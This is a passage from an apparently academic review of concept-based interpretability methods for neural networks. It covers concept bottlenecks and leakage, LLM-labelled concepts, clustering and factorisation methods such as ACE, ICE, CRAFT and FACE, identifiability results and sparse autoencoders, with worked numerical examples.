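**Concept embeddings.** A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers. For each picture, it computes one list for "stripes present" and another for "stripes absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability that stripes are present. If the lists are (1, 4) and (0, 2) and the probability is 0.8, g receives (0.8, 3.6). If a user corrects the concept to "absent", g receives (0, 2) instead. Both lists depend on the picture, so they can carry other information, such as the shape of the ears,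 and the correction doesn't erase it. In a model with a single number per concept, changing 0.83 to 1 would delete any information carried by the exact value. The drawback of using lists is that nobody knows what else they contain.

Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky designs hardly responded to corrections when they had only 22 concepts. To fix this, he adds the task loss computed with all the true concept values filled in to the training loss. Training then favours networks in which g relies on the values a user can change. The extra term lengthened training by about 10 per cent for one embedding model.

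With the extra term, a bird network with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3 per cent accuracy and responded well to corrections. Its concept predictions were about as good as those of the independent bottleneck, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights for each species, while two independent bottlenecks with different random starting values shared 4.5. Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

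He concludes that such leakage is benign when the leftover part of the representation holds what the concepts lack, and the part that a correction changes holds the information about each concept. He also argues that "interpretable" needs a measurable definition before anyone can claim that leakage makes a network less interpretable.

The overlap of the top five weights is weak support for this. Five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the extra units must account for much of the 25.7-point difference in accuracy. The named concepts alone would therefore have given the wrong species for many birds. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. That seems wrong for the network's own output. If g receives only yes-or-no values, those values account for every answer it gives,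 including the wrong ones. If the concepts are incomplete, the values don't fully account for the correct answer. His practical point is stronger, since most users would rather have a partial explanation of an accurate network than a full explanation of an inaccurate one.

He sets aside the concern that a leaky representation may carry misleading correlations, because it applies to all neural networks. But the concern matters more for a bottleneck than this suggests. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7 per cent of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. Their explanation is that many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds. If the bottleneck also carries unnamed information about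 the species, the network could rely on the background again, and no concept in the explanation would show it.

### Training with fewer labels

These networks also need concept labels, which take work to produce. Some evidence suggests that a user can manage with far fewer than one label for every concept on every image. For the cleaned bird data, a table of 112 attributes for each of 200 species is enough. The table has 22,400 entries, while labeling each photograph separately would take 1.3 million. Its drawback is that it describes species rather than individual photographs.

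Koh and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of their data. On the knees, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them, so the concept labels partly made up for the missing X-rays. On the birds there was no such gain, and the ordinary network and the joint bottleneck were the most accurate at every training set size. One reason for the difference is probably, again, that the knee concepts nearly determine the grade.

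A third option is to label only some inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga mentions semi-supervised bottleneck models of this kind among the leaky designs that still respond to corrections. The training loss needs only a small change, which is to skip any concept that has no label for a given picture. Most recent work instead uses other models to supply the labels.

### Labels written by models

LaBo and Label-free CBM, both from 2023, replace the annotators with two models. A language model writes phrases describing each class from its name. CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each picture. LaBo is built on CLIP and uses these scores as its concept values. Label-free CBM works with other image networks. It trains a new layer on the network's activations so that each unit's values follow CLIP's scores for one phrase, then trains a linear classifier to predict the class from those values.

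The user no longer labels anything, but has little control over the concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues found in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) that phrases written for a set of skin photographs included "warm to the touch" and "medical report". No photograph can show the first, and the second didn't appear in the data. A Label-free CBM's explanation of one picture of a bridegroom included "waiting at the altar".

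High accuracy is poor evidence that such concepts mean anything. With enough concept values, a linear classifier can in effect use the original activations, whatever the concepts are called, just as the sum and difference of two activations are enough to recover both. De Santis and colleagues cite work showing that random words can match the accuracy of concepts from people or language models once there are about half as many concepts as activations.

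VLG-CBM (2024) addresses both problems. It replaces CLIP's scores with GroundingDINO, a model that finds objects in a picture from a text description, to check whether each concept is visible. It also shows that a linear classifier on an untrained, random concept layer can recover the original network's accuracy if the layer is large enough, and that this works less well when each class can use only a few concepts. VLG-CBM therefore limits how many concepts have a non-zero weight for each class, and compares methods at the same limit.

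De Santis and colleagues found that leakage remained. They replaced every concept in a VLG-CBM for birds with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The resulting network came close to the ordinary network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

The labelling method caused this. VLG-CBM first assigns each concept to certain classes, then searches for it only in pictures of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the crow class, only pictures of crows can get that label, so a unit that learns to predict "bird pizza" has nearly learned to predict "crow". When the team ran the detector for every concept on every picture, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts then gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones at the strictest limits.

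### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Concepts that a language model guesses from class names may be useless for the task, or impossible to learn from the pictures. De Santis and colleagues' own method, called M-CBM, takes the candidates from an ordinary network that someone has already trained. It has six steps:

1. Run the network on the training pictures and fit a sparse autoencoder, a small model that rebuilds the activations from learned directions of which only a few are active at once. Each direction is a candidate concept. Discard those that hardly ever activate and barely affect the network's performance.
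2. For each candidate, show the language model GPT-4.1 ten pictures that activate it strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Ask for a short description that doesn't name a class.
3. Merge candidates whose descriptions mean almost the same thing.
4. For each remaining concept, pick up to 500 pictures that activate it strongly and an equal number that don't. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in each, 25 pictures at a time, with 25 strongly activating pictures as a reference.
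5. Keep the original network fixed and train a new layer to predict the concepts from its activations, skipping every picture that has no label for the concept in question.
6. Train a linear classifier with few non-zero weights to turn the predicted concepts into a class.

Step 4 yields about 1,000 labels per concept. For ImageNet, with 1.3 million training pictures and 2,648 concepts, that is roughly 2.6 million labels, less than a thousandth of the 3.4 billion needed to label every picture for every concept. Labelling cost about 14 cents per concept, and naming cost about 2 cents.

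To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts are needed to cover 95 per cent of a score. A concept's contribution to the score is its value times its weight. For one picture of a melanoma, the contributions were 5.0 for irregular dark blotches, 1.03 for the absence of even light-brown colouring, 0.76 for a "blue-white veil", 0.75 for clustered dots and globules, and −0.03 for a fifth concept. Their absolute values add up to 7.57, 95 per cent of which is 7.19. The three largest total 6.79 and the four largest 7.54, so the count is four. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies when they use five concepts on average.

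| Network | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, checking every concept on every picture | 69.1% | 64.6% | too slow to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

M-CBM comes closest to the original network on all three datasets. The team repeated the random-word test on M-CBM with the bird dataset. With three to five concepts per prediction, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than random phrases. With about ten or more, the accuracies were similar, so accuracy is then no evidence that the concept names are right.

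Some of the names are wrong. For example, some concepts for a common type of mole described skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around the mole slightly changed how the skin looked, and that GPT-4.1 described the change. They treat each name as a hypothesis, so they collect fresh labels in step 4 instead of using the autoencoder's own values.

The new labels have errors too. When GPT-4.1 labelled bird attributes for which human labels existed, it agreed with them 69 per cent of the time, or 66 per cent without the reference pictures. Showing one picture at a time raised agreement to 74 per cent, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet from 370 to 9,250 dollars. The human labels are the noisy ones that Koh and colleagues had to clean, so some of the disagreement may come from crowdworkers' errors.

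In another test, the team replaced five of the 25 reference pictures with ones showing a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the intended concept as present in 23 per cent of the pictures that showed the other attribute, compared with 20 per cent of ordinary negatives. The team calls the difference negligible, but the 23 per cent comes from only about 290 pictures, too few to rule out a modest effect.

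The choice of naming model made a much larger difference. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open-source model InternVL3.5 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 72.2 to 56.8 per cent. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more candidates merged, leaving 1,768 concepts compared with 2,648 under GPT-4.1. The original network was the same in both cases, but a user comparing the two explanations would see different accounts of what it had learned.

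People are also involved before naming starts. No single autoencoder configuration worked for all three datasets. De Santis and colleagues judged each configuration partly by looking at the pictures that activated a sample of its directions.

### What the network was made to learn

When a network in the style of Koh and colleagues is explained through its concepts, the explanation applies only to that network, because the concept loss changes what h learns. The experiment with swapped backgrounds shows this effect. An ordinary network trained on those pictures relied heavily on the background. Someone who trained a bottleneck on the same data to find out how the ordinary network worked would see wing colours and beak shapes, and would miss that reliance on the background, which was the ordinary network's main fault.

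Later designs can also prescribe where in the network each concept is learned. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, arrange a table of classes and their attributes into a hierarchy, with attributes that many classes share at the top. They train early layers on the general attributes and later layers on the specific ones. They choose the layers by measuring how many classes each layer's activations mix together, so the plan takes some account of how networks develop. But if "vertebrate" then turns up in an early layer, it does so because they trained that layer to represent it.

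There is more reason to think that M-CBM describes what a network learned unaided, because its candidate concepts come from the activations of a trained network that stays fixed throughout. After step 1, however, the procedure moves away from that network. The new layer learns to predict GPT-4.1's labels, so a concept's final value follows its name, even where the name misdescribes the direction that prompted it. The final classifier learns from the correct answers, and its training doesn't reward it for repeating the original network's mistakes.

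De Santis and colleagues compare the accuracy of the two networks, which, as with completeness scores, doesn't show how often they give the same answer. They probably agree on most pictures because they share most of their layers, but a user who wants to explain the original network's errors needs to know exactly how often they agree. In one skin photograph, the M-CBM wrongly predicted a type of skin cancer because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. This explains the M-CBM's mistake well, but it doesn't show whether the original network made the same mistake for the same reason.

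The explanation also covers only the last step of the computation. In an M-CBM, a single linear classifier turns concepts into classes, and a user can read all its weights. How the earlier layers get from pixels to the concept "black mask across eyes" is as obscure as in any other network. De Santis and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to check whether those layers rely on the mask or on something that tends to accompany it.

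Much of this is acceptable to a hospital commissioning a new system to grade knees. The hospital can decide which signs the network should use, pay for the labels and let radiologists correct the values. An auditor reporting on a network already in use can't replace it with a retrained one. The auditor needs concepts that come from that network's activations and a measure of how well those concepts reproduce its outputs.

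## Finding concepts by clustering and factorising activations

ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanations, takes its concepts from the activations of the network under study, so nobody has to name a concept first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, designed it to remove TCAV's need for labelled examples. It explains one class at a time. For Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, the procedure was as follows:

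1. Take 50 training pictures of the class.
2. Cut each picture into 15 segments, then separately into 50 and into 80, with a program that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Large segments tend to show objects and small ones textures. This gives 145 segments per picture and 7,250 in all.
3. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activations at one late layer.
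4. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for 25 centres such that the segments lie close to their nearest centre.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discard the others. Then drop whole clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures.
6. Use each remaining cluster as a set of positive examples for TCAV, which gives the concept a score for the class.

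For "basketball", the highest-scoring concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The team then checked 50 training pictures and found jerseys in 48. A user of TCAV who collected examples of balls and hoops would have missed the importance of jerseys.

### How well the clusters did in tests

Thirty people looked at groups of six image segments and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 per cent of the time when the other segments came from one ACE cluster and 97 per cent of the time when they came from a hand-labelled concept, a difference of about a third of a question out of 15. ACE had an advantage because step 5 had already removed the segments that fitted each cluster least well.

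In another test, 30 people compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the cluster 95.6 per cent of the time and described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can therefore see that the segments belong together and still disagree about what the concept is, which matters if the network responds to faces but not to people seen from behind.

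Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify concepts that the network needs. They cut 1,000 new pictures into segments and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. The network kept about 80 per cent of its original accuracy when only the segments of the five highest-scoring concepts were visible. Removing those segments instead made it misclassify over 80 per cent of the pictures it had got right. Adding or removing concepts in random order had less effect, so the scores are informative. But the researchers assigned every segment to a concept, including segments that step 5 would have discarded as poor matches, so the "jersey" concept in the test was broader than the 40 examples a user would see.

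The team also pasted pieces of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. For those classes, the pieces are enough for the network to identify the class, and their arrangement matters little.

### What the user still decides

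Instead of supplying concept labels, the user of ACE picks the class, the pictures, the segmentation program and its resolutions, the layer, the number of clusters and the rules for discarding segments. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose one that balanced textures against objects. They also tried other clustering algorithms, one of which typically produced 30 to 70 clusters per class, before settling on k-means with 25 clusters.

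Someone then has to interpret each cluster. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similar scores. The team couldn't tell whether the network represents them separately or whether they should count as one concept, "ocean". Some clusters made no sense to the team, although none of these ranked in the top five for any class.

The number of concepts a user has to interpret grows in proportion to the number of classes, as Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) point out in *ConceptExplainer*. With up to 25 clusters for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there could be 25,000 concepts. Their software groups similar concepts from different classes and lets users label the groups. They also describe ConceptExtract, a tool in which a person corrects the segments that ACE has collected.

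### Rare patterns and unwanted background

Step 5 discards most of the material. Twenty-five clusters of 40 segments make at most 1,000, so at least 86 per cent of the 7,250 segments disappear. A cluster as a whole survives only if it passes one of three tests:

- its segments come from more than half of the pictures;
- they come from more than a quarter of the pictures, and there are more segments than pictures;
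- there are more than twice as many segments as pictures.

Suppose 5 of the 50 police vans carry an unusual emblem, and the emblem accounts for 20 segments. A cluster of those 20 fails every test, because it would need segments from more than 25 pictures, more than 50 segments from more than 12 pictures, or more than 100 segments in total. If k-means instead puts the emblem in a larger cluster of ordinary logos, its segments will probably lie far from the centre and be trimmed. The explanation would then omit the emblem even if the network recognised all five vans by it.

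Ghorbani and colleagues intended the rule to exclude rare patterns, such as a patch of grass in only one picture of a police van, which they consider unrelated to the class. The rule works well for summarising what is typical of a class. But an auditor using it can miss an unusual shortcut, because it counts how often a pattern appears and ignores how strongly the network responds to it.

Clustering can also pick out patterns that are common in the pictures but matter little to the class score. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, ran ACE on 50 pictures of ambulances and found that the concepts fell mostly on the background. They attribute this to the small number of pictures, although Ghorbani and colleagues had found 50 sufficient for the classes they tested. To fix the problem, they first compute a heat map and blank out the pixels that matter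 little to the class score. The top three concepts then fell more clearly on the ambulance.

That evidence covers only one class. If the network recognises ambulances by the road, an accurate heat map would keep the road visible, but an inaccurate one might hide it. Filtering therefore makes the concepts depend on heat maps, the kind of explanation they were supposed to improve on.

### Writing activations as mixtures

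K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows striped legs in long grass has to count as either stripes or grass. Factorisation lets it be both. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method of this kind, called ICE. It writes the activations at each location in a picture as

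activations ≈ u₁ × w₁ + u₂ × w₂ + … + uₖ × wₖ.

Each w is a concept vector, and each u is a weight for how strongly that concept is present. The user chooses k, the number of concepts, and an algorithm looks for the non-negative vectors and weights that give the smallest squared reconstruction error. This method, called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), suits networks that replace negative activations with zero. Because no value is negative, concepts can only add to one another and cannot cancel out.

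A small example shows the effect of k. It has four patches, each with five activations: a flank (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), bare grass (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), legs in grass (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and a mane (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The table gives the smallest total squared error each method can reach.

| Number of concepts | Mixtures (NMF) | Clusters (k-means) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

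With one concept, NMF finds (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), a blend of stripes and grass. This rebuilds the legs exactly, but both the flank and the bare grass become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). With two concepts, NMF separates stripes from grass and leaves out the mane, leaving an error of 1. A third concept captures the mane. Clustering needs a fourth cluster for the legs, and with only two clusters, its best solution groups the mane with either the bare grass or the flank.

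The mane comes last because it has the smallest activations. NMF does not use the rest of the network, so the mane would come last even if it alone decided the class. This is a second way an unsupervised method can lose a rare or faint pattern, and it can happen without a rule for discarding outliers.

Unlike ACE, ICE can turn its concepts back into activations and run the rest of the network on them, which gives a direct measure of fidelity. Zhang and colleagues did this with 5 to 50 concepts for every class in ImageNet and in a bird dataset. Fidelity rose with the number of concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative values, was the most faithful, NMF came close, and clustering was clearly the worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for NMF and PCA.

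The team suggests choosing k by setting a required level of fidelity. This is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the time people need to read more concepts. NMF also recalculates all its vectors whenever k changes, while PCA keeps the existing ones when more are added. A user who has named ten NMF concepts and then asks for fifteen may have to redo the naming.

In a study comparing how readable the concepts are, 157 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to choose the matching concept from five, each shown as a row of example pictures.

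| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three comparisons, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The team excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, the score expected from guessing, which raises the averages somewhat. On ImageNet, people were about as confident with PCA's concepts as with NMF's, although with ResNet-50 they were right only half as often when using PCA's. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had understood a concept.

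### Sub-concepts and the network's mistakes

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but starts from the pictures that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because the goal is to explain the network rather than the labels. It cuts these pictures into rectangular crops, which avoids the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments. It averages each crop's activations over all locations, then factorises the averages.

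Including misclassified images in the analysis can suggest why a network made an error. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The researchers interpreted the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The researchers chose these names themselves, but the names suggest a cause that someone could test with other pictures of people in padded trousers.

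Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. ICE's description doesn't support this objection, since the method uses the same concept vectors at every location.

CRAFT can also split a concept that makes no sense to the user. The user takes the 10 per cent of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged different things. In a test of this step, people tried to find the odd one out among five crops from the same class. Thirty-seven people without training in machine learning were right 61 per cent of the time for the original concepts and 67 per cent for the sub-concepts. Thirty-six experts improved from 70 to 75 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The user still has to decide which concepts to split and when to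 stop.

To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each concept's weights by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how much the class score varies. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is the share of this variance that remains on average when all the other concepts' multipliers stay fixed. If the score is 3 × stripes + grass, and both weights are 1, the index is 0.9 for stripes and 0.1 for grass. The index isn't a concept's share of the score, which is three quarters for stripes in this example. In CRAFT's experiments, removing concepts in order of importance lowered the score faster with this ranking than with TCAV's.

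To test whether the explanations help people, the team showed participants pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then asked them to predict the network's answers for new pictures. The table shows their average accuracy over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT | Best heat-map method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 71.0% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 78.6% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
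| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 47.0% | 52.2% | 60.0% |

CRAFT helped people a great deal on the dataset of huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias in the data. On the images of leaves, it did only slightly better than heat maps. On the images of foxes, which tested complicated failures, people did worse with concepts than with no explanation.

### Comparing the methods as one problem

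*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that k-means, PCA and NMF all solve the same problem under different constraints. Each approximates the activations by weights multiplied by concept vectors. K-means allows one concept per input, with a weight of 1. PCA requires the vectors to be at right angles, and NMF forbids negative numbers. The table gives the paper's results for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

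| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error relative to the activations | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of weights that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the concepts between subsets of the data (lower is steadier) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The team recommends NMF as a compromise. It reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, but it gives the reader far fewer concepts to read for each picture, and its concepts change less when the data change. PCA can also miss a dog's head when every picture of the class shows one, because the head then adds no variation.

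All three errors are large, so any of these concept sets misses a good deal of what the layer has learned.

The methods described so far give each concept a single direction. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben et al., 2023) lets a concept be a subspace, which is a set of directions such as a plane. It clusters the activations and then takes the main directions of variation within each cluster. If horizontal stripes lie along (1, 0, 0) and vertical stripes along (0, 1, 0), one plane contains both, while a single direction would have to lie closer to one or halfway between them. For each picture, the user gets a map of where the concept is present and another of how much it counts towards the class.

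The method also has a completeness relation, and Kůr and colleagues cite it as a construction that rebuilds the activations exactly. Exactness is easy to achieve by keeping whatever lies outside the subspaces as one more part. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 0.5) and the class score is 2 × the first − the second + 4 × the third. The plane of stripes contributes 6 − 1 = 5, and the remainder contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. The total of 7 is correct, but 2 of the 7 points have no concept attached. A user therefore needs to know how much of the score comes from named concepts, as well as whether the total is correct.

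### Tying the concepts to the network's output

As the mane example illustrated, NMF may use its concepts to reconstruct large activations that don't affect the network's answer. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) address this weakness in *FACE*. To check how often it occurs, they took pictures that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", only 40 per cent of the pictures kept the right label.

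FACE adds a second term to the quantity that NMF minimises:

½ × squared reconstruction error + λ × KL(original probabilities, rebuilt probabilities).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities computed from the rebuilt activations differ from those computed from the original activations, and is zero when the two are identical. The user sets λ but supplies no extra labels, because the network provides the probabilities.

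| ImageNet results | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| KL, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| Loss of accuracy as concepts are removed, ResNet-34 (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

With FACE, every picture in the first check kept its label. The improvement in KL over CRAFT is small for ResNet-34 and large for the smaller MobileNetV2. The last row needs some caution, because the removal test runs the network on rebuilt activations, and FACE was trained so that these activations produce the right output. The team used only correctly classified pictures, so the results don't cover the network's errors.

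Bhusal and colleagues prove that the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities is at most √(2 × KL). For a KL of 0.220, this bound is 0.66 on average, out of a maximum possible change of 2, so the probabilities can still change a good deal.

They also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. On ImageNet and on COCO, another collection of photographs, faithfulness scores rose steeply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. This supports 25 as a reasonable choice for their networks and measures, but it doesn't show that a network has 25 concepts for a class. Choosing λ is harder. They used 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO and 100,000 for a dataset of celebrity faces, a difference of ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet and COCO, values above about 1,000 made the explanations much less faithful.

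The team also states that FACE explains whole classes rather than single pictures, that it works only for convolutional networks, and that nobody has tested whether people understand its concepts. The lack of testing matters because FACE's concepts can look quite different from those of the other methods. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. FACE's better scores give some support to that conclusion, but they apply to the whole set of concepts. Changing the faces in the pictures would be a more direct test.

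### Why different concepts can fit equally well

Two sets of concepts can each rebuild the same activations perfectly but give the user different explanations. Suppose a layer has one activation for stripes and one for grass, and the data consist of three patches.

| Patch (stripes, grass) | Weights on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Weights on (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
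| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ⅓ and ⅓ |

Both sets contain two concepts, use no negative numbers and have a reconstruction error of zero. If the class score equals the stripes activation, stripes get all the credit under the first set and grass gets none. Under the second set, the patch (1, 2) has a score of 1, and the concept (1, 2), which is mostly grass, gets all the credit for it. A user with the first set would therefore report that grass doesn't matter, while a user with the second would report that a mostly grass concept does.

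FACE can't distinguish between the two sets, because both terms of its formula depend only on the rebuilt activations, which are the same for both. The second term does help determine what is kept when there are too few concepts to keep everything.

More varied data can rule out the second set. If someone adds a patch with stripes and no grass, (1, 0), the second set can rebuild it only as ⅔ × (2, 1) − ⅓ × (1, 2), and NMF doesn't allow negative weights. In the earlier example, the flank and the bare grass ruled out other solutions in the same way, leaving only the two-concept solution, apart from scaling. Small crops probably help because they are more likely than whole photographs to show one thing at a time. But cropping can't separate two things that always appear together.

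Fel and colleagues note in their description of CRAFT that the usual algorithm for NMF, which improves the weights and the vectors in turn, is guaranteed only to reach a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve. Different starting values may therefore lead to different concepts. The steadiness scores in the 2023 comparison suggest that the concepts hold up when the data changes, but an algorithm can return the same set every time even when another set fits just as well.

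A theorem by Locatello and colleagues, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), shows that the problem doesn't go away with more data. It concerns methods that look at inputs without labels and try to recover the separate factors that produced them. Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂, each following a standard bell curve, and define

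u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that makes pictures from z₁ and z₂ can be rewritten to make identical pictures from u₁ and u₂, so a method given only the pictures can't determine which pair is the real one. If it recovers z₁ and z₂, it has mixed u₁ and u₂ together. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously, and each set has infinitely many alternatives.

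The theorem's two main assumptions are that the factors are independent and that the process turning them into inputs can take any form. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without independence (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020). Their later *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in real data that might favour one solution. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a method can work in practice, and shows only that success has to come from labels, indirect supervision, or assumptions about the data and the method.

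Bhusal and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for adding the network's predictions to NMF. The theorem doesn't apply directly to ICE, CRAFT or FACE, because all three assume that concepts add up without negative numbers, and they work on activations that training with class labels has already shaped. For these methods, it is a warning that the concepts they find depend on such assumptions.

Some assumptions are strong enough that only one set of concepts fits the activations. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that results from independent component analysis apply to activations when the concepts are independent. The technique also assumes that the activations are weighted sums of the concepts, and that at most one concept follows a bell curve. For example, if two independent concepts are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square.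 Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes the square a diamond, so the original axes can be identified from the data.

Independence is a strong assumption for pictures from one class. Jerseys, for example, appear in 48 of 50 basketball pictures. The same paper therefore proposes two criteria for concepts that tend to occur together, and proves that these criteria recover the original concepts except for their order and scale. Its methods did well on bird photographs and on artificial data with strong correlations. A user who relies on one of these results no longer has to label examples, but must know enough about the concepts to judge whether they meet its conditions.

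## Sparse autoencoders for finding concepts at scale

ICE, CRAFT and FACE describe one class at a time with a few dozen concepts. A sparse autoencoder also represents activations as a weighted sum of directions, but it covers every kind of input a layer handles and may learn from several hundred to tens of millions of directions. Researchers use it mostly on language models, which have no short list of classes and represent too many concepts to list in advance.

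### Why one unit responds to several things

A single unit in a language model often activates for seemingly unrelated inputs. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, attribute this to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units by using a combination of units for each concept.

Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three topics. Texts about law produce activations in the direction (1, 0), texts about baseball in the direction (0, 1), and texts about cooking in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first unit activates for law and cooking, and the second for baseball and cooking, so neither unit corresponds to a single topic. Later layers can still tell the topics apart as long as few texts mix them.

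A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three directions from the activations. Its encoder computes feature values, most of them zero, from which its decoder rebuilds the activations. In slightly simplified form, the definition that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give is

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z).

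The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the list of activations for one input, which in a language model is one token (a word or a piece of a word).
- z is the list of feature values, usually much longer than x.
- W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and offsets.
- σ sets negative values to zero. In the TopK version it also sets everything except the k largest values to zero.
- W_dec contains one direction for each feature, b_dec is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations.
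- S(z) measures how much is active, for example as the sum of the feature values, and λ sets how heavily that counts against the squared reconstruction error.

Suppose training has found the three directions, the offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and σ keeps only the largest value.

| Text | Activations | Law | Baseball | Cooking | Rebuilt activations | Squared error |
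|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | **5** | (3, 4) | 0 |
| Court ruling | (2, 0) | **2** | 0 | 1.2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Lawsuit over a baseball contract | (3, 1) | **3** | 1 | 2.6 | (3, 0) | 1 |

For the recipe, the encoder computes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for cooking and drops the other two values. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Representing the lawsuit takes two features, so a limit of one leaves out the baseball feature.

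Allowing more features doesn't guarantee the right ones. Law at 3 and baseball at 1 rebuild the lawsuit exactly, and their values add up to 4. Law at 2.25 and cooking at 1.25 also rebuild it exactly, but their values add up to only 3.5. If S(z) is the sum, the second description has the lower loss, and a user would read that a baseball lawsuit is partly about cooking.

### What the user supplies

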